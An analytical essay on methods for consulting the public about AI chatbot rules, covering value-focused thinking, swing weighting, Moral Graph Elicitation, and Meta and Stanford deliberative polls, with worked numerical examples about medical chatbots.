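The committee admitted in *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples, and that there was no clear definition of success to evaluate them against. It had picked the six detailed cases mainly because published accounts of them were hard to find, and it did not claim that any of them had described its risks well. The cases establish that affected people can raise questions that change what experts measure, since this happened in all three. They are much weaker evidence that the final decisions were better, since Florida Power, for example, might have found an equally acceptable site without its advisers.

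In 2008 the Council published a much larger review, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*. It drew on roughly 1,000 empirical studies, practitioner reports and theoretical analyses, according to *Bringing values and deliberation to science communication* (Dietz, 2013). The review concluded that participation, when done well, improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and leaves everyone involved better able to take part in policy. *Research Council* (2008), a notice from the US press-freedom group RCFP, highlighted the review's warning that participation done poorly "has done more harm than good".

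The review supported the 1996 approach to linking science with deliberation. Its 15 design principles include paying explicit attention to both facts and values, having outsiders check the official analysis or investigating jointly with those affected, and reopening earlier conclusions when new information arrives. According to Dietz, good practice requires going back and forth, so that public concerns help shape the questions scientists address and the science can change what people believe.

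That conclusion depends on the phrase "when done well." If people judge whether a process was done well by its outcome, the conclusion is close to true by definition. The 15 principles reduce this problem, because an organizer can check most of them before knowing the outcome. But the review gave no success rate, and Dietz thought that estimating one would probably be meaningless for such different kinds of process. Dietz edited the review with Paul Stern, who had coedited the 1996 book, so it isn't a fully independent check on the earlier proposal.

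The National Research Council found relatively few careful studies that compared different degrees of participation in otherwise similar assessments. One study of global environmental assessments found that those with more participation seemed to have much more impact. The study attributed this to the credibility and relevance that participation gave them, but assessments that already look important may also attract more participants. In a large US assessment of the effects of climate change, participants gave the exercise an average grade of a high C or a low B. Without a comparable case, the Council could not tell whether the subject, the design or a shortage of money was responsible for the low grades. It considered the evidence on particular techniques too weak to recommend any of them as best practice.

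Across environmental issues as different as forest planning and toxic waste, the subject made little difference to whether participation succeeded, and the design of the process mattered much more. This makes it a little more plausible that the approach could work for AI. Still, all of those subjects were environmental. Negotiating the drinking-water rules and collecting the missing data also took years, and a developer may replace a chatbot several times in that period.

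### The dose rule, taken in turns

In one of the committee's examples, a state considers a rule on radon in well water. Health researchers would study the people who drink the water, and farmers might then ask how it affects their animals. A decision about whether a chatbot should answer questions about medicine doses could go through similar rounds of study and questions.

1. Before testing anything, the developer brings together patients, parents, nurses and pharmacists and asks what they want from the rule and what worries them. They say that they care most about harmful errors and about people who cannot reach a pharmacist.
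2. Engineers test the chatbot on 5,000 questions and find 50 harmful errors, a rate of 1%. One participant thinks a harmful error is as bad as 50 useful answers are good. For her, answering is worth 4,950 − 2,500 = +2,450, so she wants the chatbot to answer.
3. A parent points out that children's doses depend on weight and asks whether the chatbot gets those wrong more often. The engineers split their results. Of 700 questions about children, 28 had harmful errors (4%), and of 4,300 questions about adults, 22 did (about 0.5%). For the same participant, answering about adults is worth 4,278 − 1,100 = +3,178, but answering about children is worth 672 − 1,400 = −728. She now wants the chatbot to answer about adults and refuse about children, a rule that nobody had proposed.
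4. A nurse asks what parents do after a refusal. Researchers follow up and find that 5% of them guess and give a harmful dose. In 700 refusals that makes 35 harmful doses, worth −1,750, even if everyone else comes to no harm. Refusing is now worse than answering, and she asks about a third option, in which the chatbot connects parents to a nurse by phone. Somebody would have to test that too.
5. The developer adopts a provisional rule and reopens the question when it replaces the model, much as the water negotiators planned a second round.

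The participant's ratio stayed at 50, but her policy preference changed twice because of new facts that other participants had asked for. A poll taken after the second step would have recorded "allow" as her final answer. The engineers might have thought to split the results by age themselves, but studying what parents do after a refusal is further from their usual work.

A loop like this could go on forever, and the committee warned that parties to a dispute sometimes ask for more analysis just to delay a decision. *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* therefore advised agreeing in advance on how to stop, for instance by a majority vote after a set period of discussion. Delaying a decision here leaves in place whatever the chatbot already does about doses.

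The other obvious objection is that a developer may have hundreds of rules and cannot hold months of meetings about each one. But the National Research Council reserved the full process for a small number of important decisions. For routine ones, it suggested deliberating broadly once to design a standard procedure, then reviewing that procedure from time to time. A developer could deliberate about how to handle medical questions in general and leave most individual rules to its staff. The committee also argued that skipping the early discussion can cost more in the end if the analysis missed what people were objecting to.

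It is not clear that any AI process of 2025 or 2026 has sent participants' questions back for new analysis in this way. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI took up the factual questions only after the public had finished. To work in turns, it would have had to test, for instance, how reliably the model could infer a user's intent, show participants the results and ask them to rank the replies again. A large survey such as Anthropic's offers even less opportunity for this, because a respondent who wonders how often the system makes mistakes can only guess and move on. The August 2026 proposal for citizens' assemblies would at least involve an assembly twice, but the second time it would review how institutions had behaved.

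## Asking what people want to achieve before asking about options

The drinking-water negotiators made progress once they stopped arguing about the problem and listed what a good rule would have to do. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed a general method, value-focused thinking, in which people also state what they want to achieve before anyone proposes or judges options. In *Framing public policy decisions*, Keeney used the public's values to create options, work out what information a decision needs, and evaluate the options.

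Asking about goals first suits public consultation on AI because most people know more about what they want than about how chatbots work. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot stores data can still say that she doesn't want her employer to learn about her illness.

### From a demand to an objective

Suppose a developer is deciding whether its medical chatbot should remember what users tell it. With value-focused thinking, it would go through five steps.

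1. Participants list everything that concerns them. One woman says, "The chatbot must never remember me." Another is tired of typing out her medicines.
2. The organizers turn each concern into an objective, which is something people want more or less of, such as less time spent repeating oneself.
3. They separate ends from means by repeatedly asking, "Why does that matter?"
4. They choose a measure for each end.
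5. They create options and judge how well each one serves the ends.

When the organizers ask the first woman why memory matters, she says the company would have a record of her health questions. The record matters to her because somebody might leak it and her employer might see it, and she wants to decide who knows she is ill. She has no further reason for wanting that, so it is her goal, and "never remember me" was a means to it.

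The rule she demanded depended on factual assumptions that may be false. The chatbot might keep its notes on her own phone, where the company cannot read them. Or the company might log every conversation even when the chatbot forgets it, in which case the rule would not protect her. Neither discovery would change what she wants. The developer still has to find out how each option affects her privacy, but that now happens in step 5, where engineers can test it and she does not have to guess.

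Asking why can also reveal that two people want different things. A man might say "never remember me" because an earlier chatbot kept repeating a wrong diagnosis, and he wants a fresh opinion each time. Notes stored on a phone would satisfy the woman but not him.

Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, found that people needed demanding discussions to separate means from ends, although the distinction is simple in theory. In one of his examples, the cleanup of Tillamook Bay in Oregon, interviews with residents, public agencies and technical experts led to a diagram that linked proposed actions to six fundamental objectives. The three groups shared a small set of central concerns but weighted them differently. Many residents at first refused to discuss trade-offs, but most changed their minds when the organizers gave them a workbook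 showing what each plan would do for each objective. Several explained that their real objection was to joining a process that left out their concerns.

People make some demands for their own sake, rather than to achieve something else. Gregory describes the psychologist Jonathan Baron's research on "protected values", which are rules that people hold whatever the consequences and will not trade for other benefits. For example, a person may believe that no machine should keep a record of a human being, and learning where the records are stored will not change that belief. An organizer who keeps asking why could push this person into inventing a reason.

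Factual mistakes can also affect the first step, because people list only the concerns they have thought of. If nobody in the room knows that a chatbot might confuse two family members who share an account, nobody will ask the developer to prevent it.

### Choosing measures and creating options

Some objectives have an obvious measure, such as dollars for profit. For others, the organizers have to construct one. Gregory gives a scale for the health of a river ecosystem that runs from no loss of salmon spawning area to a loss of more than 50 acres. When officials compared locations for hazardous waste in Washington State, a local Indian Nation accepted distance from known sacred sites as one measure of how well each location would preserve the Nation's culture. The participants found this far better than having no measure, though nobody thought it captured all of cultural identity.

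A measure can leave out part of what people meant. If the developer measures privacy by the number of users whose health details leak, that number won't reflect an employee reading conversations out of curiosity. The woman in the example might not mind that, but another participant might mind it more than a leak. Participants therefore need to see the measures before anyone uses them.

Stating objectives can also produce options that nobody had proposed. On the Alouette River in British Columbia, a committee of 20 people with different interests had to recommend how much water a hydroelectric company should release. They agreed on five objectives, including avoiding floods, keeping the river healthy and learning more about how it responds. This last objective led them to add monitoring studies and a permanent management council to the options. According to Gregory, the committee began in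 sharp disagreement and ended with a recommendation that everyone supported.

### Swing weighting

Objectives usually conflict, so the developer also needs to know how much each one matters. In swing weighting, a participant imagines a rule that does as badly on each objective as the worst option for that objective. She picks the objective she would most like to raise from its worst level to its best and gives that improvement, or swing, 100 points. She then gives the other swings points in proportion to how much they matter to her.

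Suppose engineers estimate the effects of three rules for the medical chatbot. (The numbers are invented, and the company keeps no other logs.) A missed warning means the chatbot fails to mention a dangerous combination of medicines because it does not know what the user takes.

| Rule | Health leaks per 100,000 users a year | Missed warnings per 100,000 users a year | Minutes a month spent repeating oneself |
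|---|---|---|---|
| Remember nothing | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Remember only a list of medicines | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Remember everything | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The woman who demanded no memory gives 100 points to cutting leaks from 40 to 0. She gives 60 to cutting missed warnings from 30 to 10, and 40 to saving 20 minutes. The total is 200, so her weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The developer rates each rule from 0 for the worst level to 100 for the best, then adds up the weighted ratings, as Hammond and Adelman did for bullets. Remembering only medicines avoids 32 of the 40 leaks, which earns a rating of 80. It earns 100 for warnings and 25 for time, because it saves 5 of the 20 minutes. Its score is

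0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 25 = 75.

Remembering nothing and remembering everything both score 50. By her own values, the best rule is one that remembers a little.

Now suppose further tests show that remembering everything would cause 10 leaks, not 40, and that remembering only medicines would cause 2, not 8. The ratings stay the same because both numbers fell to a quarter of the earlier estimates. But the swing from worst to best is now 10 leaks, so if each leak matters to her as much as before, she should give that swing 25 points, not 100. The total falls to 125, and her weights become 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. Remembering only medicines now scores 16 + 48 + 8 = 72, and remembering everything scores 48 + 32 = 80.

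If the developer had noted that privacy made up half of what she cared about, and had kept using that figure, it would have chosen the wrong rule for her. Her weight for privacy combined a value judgment with a fact:

points for a swing = how much one unit matters × the number of units between worst and best

For leaks, this was 2.5 × 40 = 100 at first and 2.5 × 10 = 25 after the correction. The 2.5 is her value judgment, while the 40 and the 10 are engineers' estimates, which she has no special knowledge of. A developer therefore can't infer someone's values from a weight without also knowing the range. The formula assumes that every leak matters equally, which may be false if a large leak would destroy trust in the company.

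### What people do with ranges

Surveys often ask how important privacy is compared with safety, without saying how much either could vary. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call such questions inadequately defined. They taught swing weighting, which takes both importance and range into account, at the US Military Academy and found that students would say they understood it, then go back to weighting by importance alone.

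Fischer (1995) tested three ways of asking people to weight attributes and found that when people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the attributes' ranges. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which people did adjust their weights to the ranges, but by less than the theory requires.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people are reluctant to change their weights when an experimenter makes a fairly artificial change to the options because they seem to have a plausible range of their own in mind when they rate importance. That may be sensible, but it can mislead a survey's sponsor. A respondent who says privacy is very important may be picturing a chatbot that constantly leaks data, and the survey will record this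 mistaken picture as part of her values.

Even when people see a number, they may not know whether it is large. Gregory cites an experiment in which Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a music dictionary. People who saw two dictionaries side by side offered far more for the one with 20,000 entries than for the one with 10,000. But when separate groups each saw only one, the smaller dictionary got higher offers, apparently because the larger one had a defect and people couldn't tell whether 20,000 entries was a lot. A participant who reads only that a chatbot causes 8 leaks per 100,000 users may have the same difficulty.

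Swing weighting has also been criticized. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, participants gave quite consistent swing weights, but these agreed poorly with weights from managers at the US Department of Energy. The study treated this as a reason to doubt the method, but the managers may have had different values from the participants.

### Trying it with the public

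In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel (1990) tested whether laypeople could do this kind of exercise. They held two "public value forums" on long-term energy policy with selected members of the West German public. Each forum combined focus-group discussion with formal questions about objectives and how much each one mattered. Keeney and colleagues found the approach feasible, but they also found conflicts between people's formally stated values and their intuitive ones, and a shift toward moderate options.

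Such a conflict can mean that a participant has not thought through an intuitive preference or that the list of objectives is incomplete, so the organizer has reason to ask more questions. The shift toward moderate options is harder to interpret because, with only two forums, it could have come from stating objectives or from spending time on the subject.

A study that compared two kinds of workshop provides better evidence. In *Testing a Structured Decision Approach*, Arvai, Gregory and McDaniels (2001) ran 14 workshops on managing the risks that hydroelectric dams pose to salmon habitat. Six groups of 7 to 10 people attended conventional workshops that concentrated on the options. Eight other groups attended similar workshops that began with objectives and then dealt with the trade-offs between them. Arvai and colleagues concluded that the groups that began with objectives made more thoughtful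 and better-informed decisions.

They had also expected people in those groups to feel more comfortable with their decisions, and reported support for their hypotheses overall. But Gregory, one of the three experimenters, later wrote that the roughly 50 adults who got fuller information on values and trade-offs experienced more stress than the other 50 or so. This is understandable because they had to face choices the others could avoid, but a sponsor that wants participants to feel good about the process may not welcome it.

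The experiment has limits as evidence for separating facts from values. People within a group influence one another, so the comparison rests on 14 groups more than on about 100 individuals. The experiment also measured success by the quality of the decisions, which doesn't show whether objectives protect a result from factual mistakes. Testing that would require giving some groups a false belief, such as an exaggerated figure for salmon deaths, and seeing whether it did less damage in the value-focused groups. Wilson and Arvai (2006), in *Evaluating the Quality of Structured Environmental Management Decisions*, raised the broader problem that the case for structured methods had rested largely on decision makers' reports of their own behavior. They set out to compare those reports with people's actual choices.

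Sponsors also have a less admirable reason to use such methods. In a second experiment, reported in *Linking prescriptive and descriptive risk communication approaches*, Arvai told people about risk policies and found more support for those he described as the product of a structured, participatory process. The readers tended to be more satisfied with the process than with the decision. A developer could therefore gain approval by advertising that it had consulted people about their values, even if the resulting rule served those values poorly.

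### Moral Graph Elicitation

Keeney's method produces objectives for a whole decision. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) began with particular situations and asked what people would pay attention to in them. They defined a value as a criterion that a person uses to make choices and that is not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but that criterion is merely instrumental. Whether the restaurant allows an intimate conversation reflects something the person cares about.

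Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, works as follows.

1. A participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. The third is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.
2. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviews the participant about what a good reply should take into account. If the participant offers a slogan, it asks about a choice the participant has made, or about someone the participant admires, and what that person would attend to.
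3. The chatbot writes a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, and the participant edits it. For the girl's question, one person wanted to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another wanted to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from living by one card to living by another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
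5. Where a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old card to the wiser one. The cards and arrows form the "moral graph". To rank the cards, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. If some people judge card B wiser than card A, and others judge card C wiser than B, the votes for B also help C.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a sample of 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. The graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place on the graph.

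The ranking sometimes favored people with relevant experience, although nobody had labeled them as experts. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and they most often expressed the value "informed autonomy". As more people's judgments came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one subject.

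People can answer these questions without knowing much about AI, which removes one source of factual error, but others remain. Someone who wants the girl to consult older people in her life is assuming that they will help her and not punish her. The interview was not designed to check such assumptions. The researchers also asked what participants themselves would attend to in replying, so the answers may not suit an AI. Klingefjord and colleagues noted, for instance, that the best role for an AI in therapy may differ from a human therapist's.

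GPT-4 also had a lot of influence because it conducted the interviews and wrote both the cards and the stories, which deliberately presented each change as a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how far a convincing story could sway people. A fairer test might give half the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If both versions won a majority, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's writing.

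The study ended with the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues were still training a model on a newer, larger graph, so they could not say whether users would like the model. OpenAI had supported the project, but its own 2025 exercise asked people to rank finished replies, which was closer to asking for policy preferences.

### Does agreement on objectives just postpone the conflict?

Nearly everyone will agree that a chatbot should respect privacy and keep people safe. Critics of abstract objectives can argue that this agreement is of little use, because the main disputes arise when someone turns the objectives into a rule, after the public consultation has ended.

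Gregory observed that people may all support "biodiversity" even though one wants to protect a natural area, another to maintain property values and a third to improve the odds of finding a cancer cure. Gregory also complained that consultations meant to include everyone often produce long lists of undifferentiated concerns and avoid controversial issues. Klingefjord and colleagues found the same weakness in a 2023 exercise in which members of the public voted on principles for Anthropic's Claude. One resulting statement was "The AI should always do the right thing."

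Value-focused thinking has an answer, provided that the organizers do not stop at the list. Suppose that a man accepts the corrected estimates for the memory rule and endorses the same three objectives as the woman. He thinks that each leak matters four times as much as she does, so he gives the swing from 10 leaks to 0 a full 100 points. If he agrees with her about warnings and time, his weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and he prefers a chatbot that remembers only medicines. She now prefers one that remembers everything. The list of objectives hid this disagreement, and the weights and ranges together reveal it. (The weights alone would not, because his are identical to the ones she gave when she was misinformed about leaks.)

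People may need help working out what their values imply in specific settings, and *Acceptable Input*, a paper on using decision analysis in public deliberation, recommends interactive methods for this. For the memory rule, that could mean showing the man and the woman which option their weights favor and asking whether they accept it. The public value forums suggest that some people won't accept it, and it is better to learn this before the developer adopts the rule.

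Moral Graph Elicitation deals with vagueness differently, by tying each value to a situation and spelling out what to pay attention to, which makes the cards much more specific than a principle like "do the right thing". But about 4% of the time, two values conflicted and participants found no wiser value that balanced them. The researchers left these conflicts out of the graph and allowed the model discretion, though these may be the cases where the public's judgment matters most.

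Asking about goals first may also make some conflicts seem resolved too early. Klingefjord and colleagues think many value conflicts are illusory because one side has offered a slogan, and their interviewer could turn even "Abortion is murder" into a values card. Participants who began with ideological statements were as likely as others to say that their cards expressed what they cared about, which is real evidence for the method. But someone who opposes abortion might agree that the card describes how to talk kindly to a frightened girl, then object strongly when the chatbot tells her where to find a clinic. The researchers would have to show participants the chatbot's replies to find out whether this happens.

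Gregory conceded that bringing disagreements into the open through a structured process takes more time and may make consensus less likely. He did not think the lack of consensus was a problem as long as decision makers could see which values led people to support or oppose each option.

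## Briefing participants before they judge

A developer can also ask the public about a rule directly, as an ordinary poll does, but explain the subject first. In the dose example, a briefing that gave the true error rate of 1% would move the first respondent, who believed it was 5%, from "refuse" to "allow". The man who thinks one error cancels out 200 useful answers would still say "refuse". If both believe the briefing, they agree on the error rate, and the developer can treat their remaining disagreement as a difference in values.

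The deliberative poll is the most developed version of this idea. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by the political scientist James Fishkin, has run several such polls on AI with Meta, which owns Facebook and sells AI glasses.

### How a deliberative poll works

In October 2023 Meta asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how they thought AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how it did this.

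1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,000 people and asked whether they would join an online discussion. About 5,500 were interested. The organizers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group.
2. Participants received briefing materials, which were also available as videos. These explained the subject and set out 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve their replies, even if the person has not been told. (An outside advisory committee vetted the materials.)
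3. Over a weekend, participants met by video in groups of about ten. Software ran the meetings. It managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who had said nothing, stepped in when someone was rude and moved the group through the proposals.
4. Near the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for everyone. Participants then returned to their groups for the next set of proposals.
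5. Participants took the survey again, rating the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). In all, 1,545 people completed the process.
6. The control group took both surveys but got no briefing and attended nothing. Of this group, 1,108 people finished.

The control group is there because opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a news story that breaks between the two surveys. The organizers therefore subtract one group's change from the other's:

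effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

On the proposal about past conversations, the average rating among US controls fell from 5.14 to 4.77, although nobody had briefed them. The average among US participants fell by about 0.96. The event therefore accounts for a fall of about 0.6, and comparing only the participants' ratings before and after would have overstated its effect by more than half.

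### What participants learned

Organizers who use a briefing to correct factual mistakes should check whether it works. The 2023 surveys included five multiple-choice questions whose answers were all in the briefing. German, Spanish and American participants improved on all five, by 3.2 to 20.5 percentage points. Brazilians improved on four and did slightly worse on the question about how chatbots work. The largest gain in every country was on the meaning of "hallucination", the term for a chatbot making something up. In Germany, the share of correct answers to that question rose from 39.5% to 60%.

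Chang and colleagues noticed that, on questions with a single correct answer, knowledge rose where "don't know" answers fell. They took this as a sign that participants were learning new facts, not necessarily replacing false beliefs. The first respondent in the dose example is confident of a figure that is five times too high, so a briefing that fills gaps may help her less than it would help someone who has never thought about error rates.

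In November 2025 the lab and Meta held another forum, on AI glasses, with 319 participants from the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reported these knowledge results:

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What a hallucination is | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
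| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

The lab concluded that the event had clarified definitions but had not necessarily improved people's understanding of how AI works. Some of the gains may also have come from taking the same quiz twice. A comparison with the control group could have shown how much, but in both 2023 and 2025 the lab published knowledge scores only for participants.

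More basically, the quiz covered few of the facts on which the proposals depend. Participants had to judge, for example, whether AI glasses should constantly process their surroundings and decide for themselves what to record. A sensible answer depends on how often the glasses would record a stranger by mistake and who could see the recordings. A participant could get all five questions right and be badly wrong about both, while another might fail because she does not know the term "frontier AI", yet have an accurate idea of what the glasses record. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how many factual mistakes remained in the final ratings. For a briefing on medicine doses, the quiz would need to include a question about the error rate.

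### How far opinions moved

In 2023, Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries. They found statistically significant effects in 30 of the 144 comparisons: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. If the event had no effect, about 7 would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the movement is very probably real. But the tests treated participants as independent, and people who spend a weekend in the same group of ten influence each other, which makes chance results more likely than the 5% threshold implies. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford center that houses the lab, gives the number of small groups as 166, which for some purposes is closer to the real sample size than the 1,545 participants.

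Some effects also depend heavily on how the controls' answers changed. The largest effect in Germany was on whether chatbots should take their information mainly from organizations in the user's own country. Participants' scores rose from 5.32 to about 5.8, while controls' scores fell from 6.02 to 5.49. Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' change gives an estimated effect of about 1 point, but just over half of that comes from the unexplained fall among people who did not attend.

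The German groups already differed on 13 of the 36 proposals at the start. One possible reason is that only 40% of the Germans invited to the event took part, whereas 81% of the controls returned the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may think differently from people willing to fill in another questionnaire. The formula removes a constant difference between the groups, but not a tendency for their views to change in different ways.

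Most ratings did not change detectably. The lab argued that these are worth reporting too, because participants kept their opinions after hearing the arguments against them. That is fair as a description of the group, but individual ratings can change even when the average doesn't. If 30 people raise their rating by 2 points because the briefing corrected one mistake, and 30 others lower theirs by 2 points because it corrected the opposite mistake, the average stays the same.

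The forum on AI glasses produced some larger changes. Opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and record on their own rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for recording only when the user says so rose from 72.5% to 85.5%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. Participants worried about leaks and about bystanders who had not agreed to be recorded. Some made an exception for people with disabilities, who might need the glasses to interpret their surroundings without asking permission every time.

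Support for one compromise, in which the glasses choose what to record but ask first, rose from 41.3% to 46%, and opposition rose from 29.4% to 32.9%. Both could rise because the share with no answer fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. The average rating hardly changed. Reporting only that support grew by almost 5 points would be accurate but would omit that people without an opinion had formed opinions on both sides.

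This forum also had a control group, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared it with participants only before the event, when the two groups gave similar ratings to all but two proposals. The changes above therefore compare participants' ratings before and after the event, without adjusting for changes in the control group. The average rating for always-on glasses fell by 0.76 on the 0 to 10 scale, about twice the drift among American controls in the 2023 example. The event probably caused some of that fall, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

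The forums also asked whether AI had a positive impact on participants' lives. After deliberation, 54.4% of American participants said yes in 2023 and 47.2% in 2025, a fall of 7.2 points. The lab's text gives the fall as 9.7 points, which does not match its table. Before deliberation, the share fell further, from 49.8% to 38.2%. The participants were different in the two years, so some of the change may come from who took part.

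Within each forum, by contrast, the share with a positive view rose in all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, by between 1.1 points (South Africa) and 11.8 points (Turkey). Five of the ten samples come from a 2024 forum on AI agents, which had nearly 900 participants and 1,033 controls, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). People who know little about AI may be too pessimistic about it, and information may correct that. But an enjoyable weekend organized with an AI company might also make people more positive about AI, whatever they learned.

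Also in November 2025, the lab ran its first forum involving several companies. The topic was AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part, and that Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were involved. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that ask users about their culture over ones that guess it from location or language.

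The finding about approval shows developers what would make people more comfortable, but people's answers also depend on a factual assumption. Someone who would let an agent pay her bills as long as she approves each payment is assuming that she would notice a wrong one. If she learned that most users press "approve" without looking, she might not want the agent to have access to her bank account.

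### The Norwegian poll

A smaller poll in Norway had a better comparison group. In 2022 researchers asked members of the public whether the government should use AI in deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release on parole. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, report that participants became more supportive of AI in these decisions after learning more about them.

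Arnesen, in *Enhancing public sector AI*, describes how researchers recruited 207 people from a random draw of about 24,000 in the national population register. They assigned one group to discuss AI and the other to discuss carbon capture and storage. Everyone received briefing materials on their topic beforehand. During the five-hour event, participants talked in small groups on Stanford's platform and questioned experts, then retook the survey they had answered earlier.

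The comparison group also read a briefing and spent an afternoon in civil discussion with strangers. If merely taking part makes people warmer toward government plans, it should have affected both groups. The controls in the Stanford forums had no such experience.

The data are in a supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). On a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), the AI group's average for parole rose from 3.58 to 4.49, from mild opposition to mild support. The comparison group's average fell from 3.49 to 3.42. Across the three decisions, support rose by roughly 0.85 to 1 point more in the AI group than in the comparison group. These effects are large compared with most of those in the 2023 forum, especially since this scale is shorter.

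The poll has weaknesses. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the people drawn from the register took part, and 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants. Participants also rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test. The AI group's rating of its knowledge of AI improved by about 0.4 on a five-point scale, while the comparison group's barely changed. But people can feel well informed after an expert session and still be wrong about how a parole algorithm works.

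Arnesen and colleagues present the results as experimental support for earlier studies in which people who knew more about AI were more in favor of using it. The experiment shows that the AI event raised support, but not that knowledge was the reason, because the researchers varied which event people attended, not what they knew. A participant might have become more supportive of AI in parole decisions because she learned how caseworkers make them now, because an expert seemed trustworthy, or because the others in her group were in favor.

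### Was it the facts that changed people's minds?

A deliberative poll combines briefing and discussion, so comparing its participants with a control group that gets neither cannot separate the two effects. Suppose four groups answer the dose question. The table uses invented numbers to show how many in each group say "allow".

| Group | If the briefing did most of the work | If the discussion did most of the work |
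|---|---|---|
| No briefing, no discussion | 40% | 40% |
| Briefing only | 58% | 42% |
| Discussion only | 42% | 58% |
| Briefing and discussion | 60% | 60% |

The Stanford forums have data for only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both columns, so a sponsor would see a gain of 20 points either way. If the briefing caused the gain, the sponsor could save a lot of money by mailing people a leaflet. If the discussion caused it, the new figure might reflect better reasoning or the influence of a few persuasive speakers.

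Adding a survey between the two stages would help separate what happened before the discussion from what happened during it. South Korea did this in 2017, when a public panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes how organizers surveyed the panel before it had any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day discussion. Some doubt would remain, because people who know they will soon have to defend their views may read more carefully than people who just get a leaflet, and the news may also change during the discussion stage.

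*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites experiments by Farrar and colleagues (2010) and Sandefur and colleagues (2022) that separated the procedure's components. So the data missing from the Stanford design are practical to collect, though doing so requires more participants.

A developer that filled in the missing rows with simulated people would spend much less but could get the effect of its briefing badly wrong. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested this approach on the Korean case by building AI agents from the records of real survey respondents. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. Letting the agents debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

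The briefing contains arguments for and against each proposal, so the organizers can't measure the effect of its facts alone, even in a group that only reads it. A persuasive argument can change what people think is important without correcting any mistake. To isolate the effect of a fact, the organizers would have to give two groups the same text but include the sentence "1 in 100 answers contains a harmful error" in only one version.

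Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment with a similar problem. Researchers randomly assigned more than 4,000 Americans to discuss a political topic, such as tax reform, with one of six AI models, while a control group discussed travel. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the resulting differences to the conversations. But a model can supply facts, make arguments and flatter the user in the same reply, so random assignment doesn't show which of these caused the differences. To judge whether the models' influence was healthy, the researchers compared it with opinion changes in four deliberative polls, assuming that those changes came mainly from good influences such as information, reflection and discussion. They call this assumption reasonable, and it may be, but the polls don't establish it.

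Knowledge scores also cannot show whether participants changed their answers because of the facts they learned. Suppose 200 people attend a poll on the dose rule, 60 of them learn the true error rate, and 30 switch from "refuse" to "allow". The published totals would be the same whether all 30 were among the 60 learners and switched because of the error rate, or none of them were and they switched after hearing a man in their group describe living two hours from a pharmacy.

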